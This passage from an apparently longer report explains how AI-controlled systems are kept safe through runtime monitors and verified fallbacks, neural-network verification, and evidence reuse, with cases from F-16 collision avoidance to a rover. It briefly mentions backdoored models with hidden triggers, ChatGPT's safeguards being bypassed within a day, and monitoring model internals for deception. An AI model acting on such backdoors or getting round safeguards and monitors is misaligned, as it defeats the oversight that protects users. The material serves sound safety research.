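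Suppose the car approaches the lorry at 20 m/s and the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second. When the gap is 51 metres, the fallback can still stop the car in time. By the next check the car will have moved 2 metres, and the remaining 49 metres will be too short. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at 51 metres, while the car is still inside the region. If the AI might also accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the monitor has to switch at about 53.4 metres, because the car would be moving faster when the fallback took over.

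Switching late can cause a serious crash even if the fallback works perfectly. If the fallback takes over at 40 metres, the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s, half its original speed. Errors in the monitor's information have a similar effect. If the sensors overestimate the gap by 5 metres, a monitor set to switch at 50 metres will switch at 45, and the car will hit the lorry at about 7 m/s. If the road is slippery and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 60 metres, and a car that switches at 50 metres will hit the lorry at about 9 m/s.

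Phan and colleagues list three ways to leave enough margin. Engineers can shrink the region by the furthest the system could move in one time step, simulate the next step with a model of the system, or calculate every state the system might reach in that step. A larger margin allows for more uncertainty but makes the monitor interrupt the AI more often.

The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the AI. According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original Simplex design stayed in control forever after a switch. Their version returns control once the system is well inside the recoverable region, or once a simulation predicts no further switch for some time. This prevents the two controllers from repeatedly swapping control at the boundary.

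### Why the AI's own behaviour still matters

A monitor can hide an AI's mistakes from its developers and from the training process. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. In one version, software replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable command. The researchers then tested both kinds from the same 1,000 starting states. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. An AI's good safety record with a monitor therefore doesn't show that it would be safe without one.

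Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. As with any separate protection, the accident rate depends on how often the AI needs intervention and how often that intervention fails. A developer who wants to claim a very low accident rate will therefore often still need some evidence of how often the AI needs intervention.

### Checking a plan instead of a controller

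The traditional design requires engineers to verify the fallback before the system enters service. This is practical for a controller that only brakes, but much harder for one that steers several aircraft away from one another, because the equations for how aircraft turn are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need to verify the fallback in advance by checking individual plans during operation. The fallback can then be a neural network or any other program that usually produces good plans.

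In the car example, the AI might propose accelerating for the next tenth of a second. The fallback turns this into a complete plan by adding "then brake until the car stops". The monitor simulates the plan, and if the car stops short of the lorry, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. A tenth of a second later, the AI and the fallback produce a new plan. If that plan ends in a collision, the monitor rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. The car therefore always has a plan that the monitor has already found safe.

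Mehmood and colleagues prove that this design is safe whatever the AI and the fallback produce. The system starts with a safe plan, and at each step it either continues with that plan or replaces it with another safe one, so it never runs out of safe plans. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The system has a safe plan when it starts.
- The monitor accepts a plan only if the plan is safe forever, including after its last command. A car can meet this condition by stopping and a drone by landing, while aircraft in flight might circle without crossing paths.
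- The monitor's model of the system is accurate, and any outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, stay within the range that the engineers allowed for.

The monitor also needs to know the system's current state, or at least a range that certainly contains it. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers who verify a fallback in advance need an accurate model too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, for runtime assurance in general, the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model.

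The proof doesn't require the check to finish on time, because a system whose check is late can keep following its stored plan. However, a monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, and the AI would never control the system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the AI keeps full control when each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components will rarely meet all three conditions, so engineers have to measure how often their own monitor interferes.

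### Simulated F-16s and robots

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, all pointing at its centre, and an ordinary autopilot was set to fly each one straight across. The fallback was a set of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. For comparison, they also ran the same networks without the monitor. Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other count as a near collision, and the monitor required a gap of 1,500 feet.

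| Number of aircraft | Smallest gap with the neural networks alone | Smallest gap with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

The four-aircraft test shows an advantage of checking plans. On their own, the networks kept the aircraft safe by sending them on long detours, whereas the monitor let them stay much closer to their intended paths. In the test with 15 aircraft, the aircraft ended up flying in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

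If the proof's assumptions hold, the gap can never fall below 1,500 feet, so the simulations are mainly evidence of how much the monitor interferes. The simulations met those assumptions easily because the monitor knew every aircraft's exact state and approved a joint plan for the whole group, so no outsider was flying unpredictably. Computing time could also be a problem in practice. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. With 15 aircraft, a single processor could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft take nearly two minutes to cross the circle.

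A simpler test, with seven simulated robots moving on a flat surface, did allow for measurement errors. The monitor calculated a region that each robot was certain to stay within, given the possible errors in its measured position and speed, instead of simulating a single future. This took about 1.5 milliseconds. The regions grew over time because small errors in speed add up, so a less accurate sensor would make the monitor reject more plans. In another test, with 12 robots and no measurement errors, the monitor rejected ten proposals, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

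### Learned controllers on real machines

Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems in which a neural network was the high-performance controller. One was an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The fallback was a standard linear controller, and they verified in advance which states it could recover from. They approximated those states with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and calculated an "instability index" that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

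Because the researchers had done most of the work in advance, calculating the index took less than half a millionth of a second. But they left out the step of predicting the next state, which they acknowledge is necessary for a guarantee. They had little computing time to spare, and they believed the real recoverable region was much larger than the ellipsoid. To check, they simulated the fallback from many points on the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. These simulations are good evidence, but they aren't a proof.

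The other system was a small rover that drove itself along an office corridor about 20 metres long. A network trained in simulation controlled its speed and steering, while the monitor used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the speed the network could request, to 2 metres per second. The rover reached the end of the corridor, and the monitor slowed it where the walls were close.

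Nesti and colleagues chose the rover's distance limits by experiment because its wheels slid on the floor. They kept the side limits small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. They considered this safe partly because the network's speed commands were normally capped at 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that cap, so one successful run under attack is weak evidence that the side limits would prevent a collision at higher speeds.

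In both systems, the neural network ran separately from the monitor and fallback. A small program called a hypervisor divided the computer into two isolated parts, so that a crash or an attack in the network's part could not easily spread. If the pendulum's network failed to produce an output in time, the monitor could detect this and switch to the fallback. The separation meant extra work for the researchers, who had to divide the sensors and processors between the two parts and tune the timing carefully.

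### What a monitor can watch

The monitors described so far mostly watch the physical state of the system and its surroundings. An AI that interprets camera images can fail in ways that are hard to detect from outside, so engineers may also want to watch the AI itself. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, designed a monitor for a neural network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it is pointing. The monitor can use three kinds of information:

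- **The environment.** Trusted sources outside the AI, such as a second position sensor or the pilot's controls, show whether the aircraft is where the network places it.
- **The AI's internal state.** The network's confidence in its answer, or the values inside it, may show that an image is unlike those in its training data.
- **The AI's behaviour.** Its outputs over time may be impossible or erratic. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees off course for more than 10 seconds.

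These kinds of monitor support different claims. A trusted position sensor lets engineers argue from its known accuracy. The network's confidence scores are a weaker basis, because a network can be very confident and wrong. Nesti and colleagues mention that small malicious changes to an image can cause this. Engineers who rely on confidence scores must also measure how often they miss errors, which again requires performance prediction. Behavioural rules catch wild outputs but not plausible mistakes, such as an estimate that is consistently 5 metres too far left.

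When the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft can switch to estimating its position from its recent speed and direction, or it can stop and contact a remote operator. He and colleagues tested the design only in a flight simulator, where the failures they studied included dirt or an insect on the camera lens.

How often a monitor intervenes can depend heavily on its threshold. In their simulations, which started from a range of positions and directions, nearly every run strayed more than 30 feet from the centreline, about half strayed more than 40 feet, and none strayed more than 50. A monitor set at 30 feet would interrupt almost every run, while one set at 50 feet would never intervene in runs like these. Engineers can use the 50-foot threshold only if the runway is wide enough for the aircraft to recover from that distance.

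### The record of automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since late 2014. It monitors a human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system combines navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

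Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and brought the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

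Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system. The earlier accident record makes the number plausible. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this type between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. By AFRL's count, Auto GCAS saved ten aircraft between 2014 and July 2020, or nearly two a year. The comparison is rough because the number of aircraft and their flying hours will have changed.

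Counting saves is partly a matter of judgement. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of another fighter, the F-22, but Lockheed Martin considers only one definite, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot had not realised how low the aircraft was.

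The record is strong evidence that the system saves lives, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this type. Even with no failures, 12 successes would support 95% confidence only that the system works at least 78% of the time when needed. Supporting 98% with the same confidence would take 149 successes in a row. Evidence for the 98% figure has to come from flight tests, analysis of past accidents and knowledge of how the aircraft manoeuvres.

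### Learned controllers and accurate information

The evidence from these four systems covers different combinations of controller and fallback.

| System | Normally in control | Fallback | How the monitor knows the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated F-16s | Ordinary autopilot | Neural networks that propose plans | Exact values from the simulator |
| Pendulum | Neural network | Linear controller | Sensors that measure two angles |
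| Rover | Neural network | Speed limits and a stop | Lidar distances |
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Automatic roll and pull-up | Navigation data and a terrain map |

Three of the four included a learned component, but only the pendulum and the rover used one as the main controller, and both networks were tiny by modern standards. Auto GCAS, the only system with years of real service, monitors people. This matters less for a monitor that checks only the physical state, because it works the same way whether a person or a network is in control.

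All four relied on accurate knowledge of the state, which is a more serious limitation. None of the monitors had to recognise a pedestrian or predict what another driver would do. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state, and they warn that reconstructing it from incomplete observations is prone to error. Even good instruments can fail along with the protection that uses them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a partial power failure on one F-16 in South Korea disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS.

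The evidence therefore supports monitors and fallbacks most strongly where simple instruments can measure the danger and a safe manoeuvre is always available. A warehouse robot that can stop at any time is a good candidate. A car in city traffic is a much harder case, for the same reasons that its braking is hard to limit.

### Extending the design to foundation models

Robots and vehicles increasingly use foundation models, large general-purpose models that can interpret images or follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such a model outside the part of the system that people have to trust. The model can help interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it doesn't control the machine directly. A learned controller drives the machine in normal operation, and a Simplex-style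 monitor can switch to a verified fallback.

The foundation model also helps to build a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects around the machine, their positions and their relationships. Ordinary software can check this description against rules, which it can't easily do with the numbers inside a neural network. The perception system should report each pedestrian along with its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which the detection is likely to be reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". A delivery robot could then slow down whenever part of the pavement ahead was unknown, without having to identify what was there.

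This is a research agenda, so it proposes a design to test and doesn't show that the design has prevented accidents. Zheng and colleagues accept that sensor noise and unfamiliar surroundings will cause errors in the world model. If the model's description omits a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on it will approve a route through that person. The design makes the AI's claims easier to check, but an independent sensor, such as the rover's lidar, would be a stronger basis for the most important safety rules.

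Software agents often have no equivalent of braking. Stopping an agent halfway through reorganising a company's database, for example, might leave the database unusable. Engineers can create a recoverable region by taking a backup first and allowing only changes that the backup can undo. The fallback is then to restore the backup, and the monitor has to intervene before the agent does anything irreversible. This works for files and databases but not for emails, which nobody can reliably take back. The monitor would have to judge whether an email is harmful before the agent sends it. That usually takes another language model, and engineers would have to measure how often that model is wrong.

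## The case for understanding how the system works

A record of safe operation covers only situations like those in the record, and an operating constraint covers only hazards that somebody foresaw. People who favour a third approach argue that engineers must also be able to explain why the system behaves safely. Even the limits on the cooling valve depended on knowing that more water always lowers the temperature.

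*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) draws a parallel with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably explain part of the improvement, but more load tests on finished bridges could hardly have achieved it alone.

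### How analysis supplies confidence in conventional software

The developers of flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems get most of their confidence from examining the design. For the most critical software, tests mainly check the assumptions behind that examination. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby observe that after a major system failure, the press and public usually complain that the developers didn't test enough.

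The work starts with hazards. Engineers ask, for example, what would happen if an output were late, wrong or missing. They then write requirements for the system's effects on the world, a specification for the software, and finally the code. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking into three tasks, which the cooling valve can illustrate:

- **Intent.** The specification must achieve the requirement. If the software keeps the valve between 40% and 60% open, the physics of the tank must keep the contents between 60°C and 90°C.
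- **Correctness.** The code must meet the specification. Engineers can prove that the limit returns a value between 40% and 60% whatever the AI requests, including odd cases such as a missing value.
- **Innocuity.** Code that serves no requirement must do no harm. If the programmers installed a whole library to use one function, the rest of the library must have no way to move the valve.

Engineers who carefully analyze how a system works can be confident, though never certain, that its software has few or no faults. Someone who is 95% confident in the analysis accepts a 5% chance that a fault remains. Conservative Bayesian inference needs this kind of prior confidence before a feasible amount of testing can support a strict reliability claim.

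Analysis can also miss how components will interact. In many disasters, each component worked as required, but together they behaved in a way that nobody had anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among their examples, and suggest that engineers often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Engineers also have to understand the people and equipment around the software.

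Engineers can't check a neural network for correctness in this way without a full specification. Researchers instead write down a few properties that any acceptable network should have, and try to prove that a given network has them.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a very large table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how other researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, reducing the storage needed by a factor of 1,000. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

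For example, the network should advise a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers express this condition as a range for each input, and together the ranges define a region with too many points to test one by one. A verification tool has to either prove that the network never advises "no turn" in that region or find a point where it does.

The tool does this by calculating bounds. Take a toy network with one input x, which lies between 1 and 3:

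h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)  
h₂ = max(0, x − 2)  
y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the property is that y always exceeds 0.5. Over the whole region, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 0. That bound is too loose to prove the property because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 3. The tool splits the region at x = 2. In the lower half, h₂ is always 0, so y is at least 1. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 3 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at least 2. This proves the property for every x in the region without running the network on any of them. A large network may need an enormous number of splits.

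A proof of the ACAS Xu property covers one piece of advice. It doesn't show that the two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how they move and what the network advises over the following seconds. Bak and Tran analysed the whole encounter. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows the advice instantly, and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to get a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards from every near collision, defined as a horizontal gap of less than 500 feet at the same altitude, to check whether an encounter that began at long range could lead to it.

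Within a minute, Bak and Tran found encounters in which the system failed, and the original networks, without rounding, failed in them too. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

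Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, it produced an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters. Across 150 million of these encounters, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a near collision, whereas the analysis found a near collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. An engineer could in principle turn that range into an operational design domain, but those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the proof would help few unmanned aircraft. The proof also covers only the version that rounds its inputs.

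### How large a network the tools can handle

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools on ACAS Xu and other problems in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both times with a refined form of bounding and splitting. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

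| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule, such as turning when an aircraft approaches head-on |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |
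| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

The 94% success rate applies to problems that researchers chose for a contest, and many concern tiny changes to one image. Six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to be verifiable give a better indication of the difficulty. One of them labelled 83.5% of small test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay right if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the tool could prove this for only 60.3% of the pictures. It ran out of time on 14.3%, even with more than 15 minutes for each.

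The sentence filter shows how hard it is to state a useful property about language. One version recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A proof covers everything in the box, but not a new rewording that falls outside it or any mistake by the language model that produced the numbers.

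The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. When tools disagree, the organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may go unnoticed. The second-place tool had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One remedy, which the organisers call a longer-term goal, is to make each tool output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

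Zheng and colleagues report that the large general-purpose models behind chatbots pose severe problems of scale and specification. They add that even a verified property helps in practice only when engineers can connect it to a requirement of the whole system.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bak and Tran's study has the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI in general. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings. For ACAS Xu, this model consists of equations for how the aircraft move. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as the aircraft always staying at least 500 feet apart. A verifier provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system with such a guarantee "Guaranteed Safe AI".

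Advocates of understanding how a system works argue that tests can't provide the same assurance, especially when somebody is trying to make the system fail. A malicious developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger, and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. Ordinary weaknesses are also easy to miss. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

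The word "guaranteed" covers claims of different strength. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit which improves with more computing time. All of them depend on the world model, which should include every future effect that bears on the specification. Such a model is feasible for two aircraft flying in straight lines and gentle turns. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the model would have to include what patients do after reading the advice, and the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or world models at once when nobody can settle on one.

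Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals "speculative" because they think the understanding needed to avoid faults in AI is currently out of reach. One reply is that the guarantee applies to the whole system, so the verifier may not need to explain the AI's internals. For example, the monitor for the simulated F-16s checked each plan without examining the neural networks that helped to produce it. This reply is convincing for narrow physical tasks with a good model and a safe fallback manoeuvre, but it is weak for open-ended tasks, which lack a good world model.

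*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas, but describes the necessary world models as still challenging to construct. It also lists the option of having an AI write what it has learned as ordinary code, then verifying the code instead of the network. This suits some kinds of knowledge better than others. A physicist who discovers a method for steering a rocket can usually write it as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their mother.

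### Causal models of the system and its surroundings

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Whether failures are independent depends on what causes them. In an invented example, a car hits a pedestrian only if both its cameras miss the person. Each camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and 1 in 20 in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 10% of the time. Multiplying the cameras' average miss rates gives about 1 double miss in 29,000 pedestrians. But rain affects both cameras, and multiplying their miss rates separately for each kind of weather, then taking the weighted average, gives about 1 in 4,000.

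A structural causal model makes such connections explicit by expressing each quantity as a function of its direct causes and some random variation. Rain and darkness might determine visibility, and visibility and distance might determine whether a camera detects someone. An engineer can then ask what would happen if the car slowed down in rain, even if it has rarely done so.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Burton et al., 2026) proposes building safety cases on models of this kind. The models combine causes, probabilities and fixed rules, and cover conditions inside and around the system. They are meant to define the conditions for safe operation in a form that people can read and software can check. In the paper's driving examples, engineers use the model to find hazards and derive safety requirements from them. If a requirement later changes,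 engineers can trace which hazards it was meant to control.

Burton and colleagues present this as a way to reduce uncertainty, especially about whether the written requirements capture what safety means in a complex environment. They still expect the AI to have shortcomings and rely on runtime monitoring to counteract them. The model also needs a source for its probabilities, and the analysis will miss any cause that nobody thought to include.

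*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a related model while the system is running. Its example is a self-parking car that needs to detect objects. A hazard analysis identifies the conditions that affect detection, and a probabilistic network combines these with the uncertainty in the data and the detector. As conditions change, the car updates its expected performance and the uncertainty of that estimate.

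Some AI systems also learn their own world model to predict what will happen next. The University of York questions whether such models can represent the assumptions, causes and operating limits on which a safety claim depends. Accurate prediction in familiar conditions doesn't show that they can, because a model may rely on correlations that no longer hold when conditions change.

### How far interpretability supports a safety claim

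Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it might one day let engineers divide a network into parts and analyse how each can fail, as they already do with machines. To support a safety claim, the explanation has to cover the range of inputs in that claim, because knowing why a model refused one dangerous request doesn't show that it will refuse others.

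*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about single inputs to small regions around them. One experiment tested whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word fragment after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. With a safety margin of 1.5 in the calculation, the method certified 54% of cases at one size of change, but some certificates in the experiments were wrong. A margin of 2 removed the known errors and reduced the share certified to 40%. Choosing a margin because checks stop finding errors is a form of testing, and the GPT-2 checks used only 50 different inputs for each size of change. Fifty successes would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%.

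A full explanation of a large model might show why it would not deceive its users, but the GPT-2 experiment tested a much narrower property of a much smaller model. Interpretability could also support a weaker claim if developers used it to monitor the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Such a monitor could miss some cases, so a safety case that relies on it needs an estimate of how many. Developers can measure the miss rate on examples they create, but the result applies to real use only if real deception produces similar internal activity.

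### Whether the people who decide understand the case

Someone also has to understand the evidence well enough to decide whether to deploy the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. Developers now work under more time pressure, and AI can generate a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through.

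Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They should also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. The underlying argument should identify its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. For example, Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flies straight. That was enough to show that ACAS Xu's prototype networks were dangerous, because a system that fails in easy conditions is not safe, but it would not be enough to show that another system was safe among aircraft that turn.

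The researchers tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its safety-critical code. They wrote the required statements and devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but haven't yet tried those tests on anyone. They also found that such a manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which leading developers don't currently make available to customers.

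## Whether past results hold after the system or its surroundings change

A measured failure rate describes one version of a system in one set of surroundings, but developers keep updating AI systems and users keep using them in new settings. Engineers who rely on prediction therefore have to show that old results still apply. Relying on constraints avoids part of this problem, since the limits on the cooling valve work equally well whichever network controls it. Many AI systems, such as those that give medical advice, have no such limits.

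### Why fixing one mistake can cause another

When programmers fix a fault in ordinary software, they usually change a few lines, trace which other parts depend on them, and repeat the tests that the change might affect. In a neural network, the same weights help produce nearly every answer, so there are no separate lines for separate cases.

A toy X-ray network flags pneumonia when 2a + b is more than 5, where a measures the size of a shadow and b its brightness. A healthy patient with a = 2 and b = 1.5 scores 5.5, which is a false alarm. Retraining fixes this by cutting the first weight from 2 to 1.5, which lowers the patient's score to 4.5. But a second patient, who has pneumonia, has a = 2.5 and b = 0.5. The old network scored this patient 5.5 and flagged the disease, while the new one gives 4.25 and misses it.

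Real networks have millions of weights or more, and Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how retraining will change any but the simplest networks. Adelard expects each change to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones, sometimes on inputs that seem unrelated to the fix. Even the order of the training examples can affect the result. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat all their testing after almost any change to the data, the model or the training process. To support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand trials, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure for every version. A developer that retrained monthly would need 36,000 a year, and for many tasks a person would have to check each answer.

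Changes to a system or its surroundings undermine "proven in use" arguments, which infer that a component is safe from its long record of safe operation. Safety standards for industrial electronics and for cars recognise such arguments. After a component is retrained, however, that record covers only the earlier version.

The record may also mix several versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a fleet may run more than one version at once while an operator introduces an update in phases. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one once in 500, but the new one handles only a tenth of the uses. The fleet then fails about once in 3,400 uses, but it will fail once in 500 when every machine has the update. An assessor can spot the new version's higher failure rate early only if the log records which version produced each result.

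A network's performance can also get worse without anyone changing the network. Engineers design conventional software to work across its whole specified range, whereas a network tends to do best on the inputs that were most common in training. A slowly deteriorating sensor or a new way of running a plant can shift the inputs towards ones the network handles badly. Developers can guard against this by training on a wider range of data, but Adelard warns that the network may then be less accurate in ordinary conditions.

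### Carrying credit across a change

Discarding the old record after every change wastes useful evidence, but reusing all of it may be dangerous. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose counting part of the record. They extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with what an assessor can justify.

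In their example, a driverless car has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

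On these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer would. The winter evidence is this weak because the assessor is only 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor starts with a 20% doubt that the car meets its goal in summer. In the worst case, half of that doubt consists of possibilities in which the car is excellent in winter but not good enough in summer, and winter driving can't provide evidence against those. If the assessor were only 80% confident that summer is no worse, such possibilities could make up all of the doubt, and the winter record would not help.

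The assessor needs a reason to believe "no worse" that doesn't come from the old record. Counting adverse scenarios is a sensible start, but it includes only the hazards someone has listed. Suppose the car fails in 1 in 2,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 others, which makes summer look about 30% safer than winter. If 5% of summer scenarios involve crowds of cyclists, and the car fails in 1 in 1,000 of those, summer is about 30% more dangerous.

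The car stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Earlier CBI papers applied similar reasoning to a new system that replaces an old one. For a retrained network, the belief is harder to justify because nobody can predict the side effects of retraining. A developer can run both versions on the same test cases, but the comparison won't show which is more dangerous if serious failures are too rare to appear in the tests.

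Another option is to credit past results to a part of the system that hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a car's conventional safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate might stay roughly constant while the developer retrains the network. They call this only a first approximation, since the retrained network may make new mistakes that the subsystem doesn't catch.

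### Forecasting a rate that keeps changing

Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, start from the expectation that the failure rate will change.

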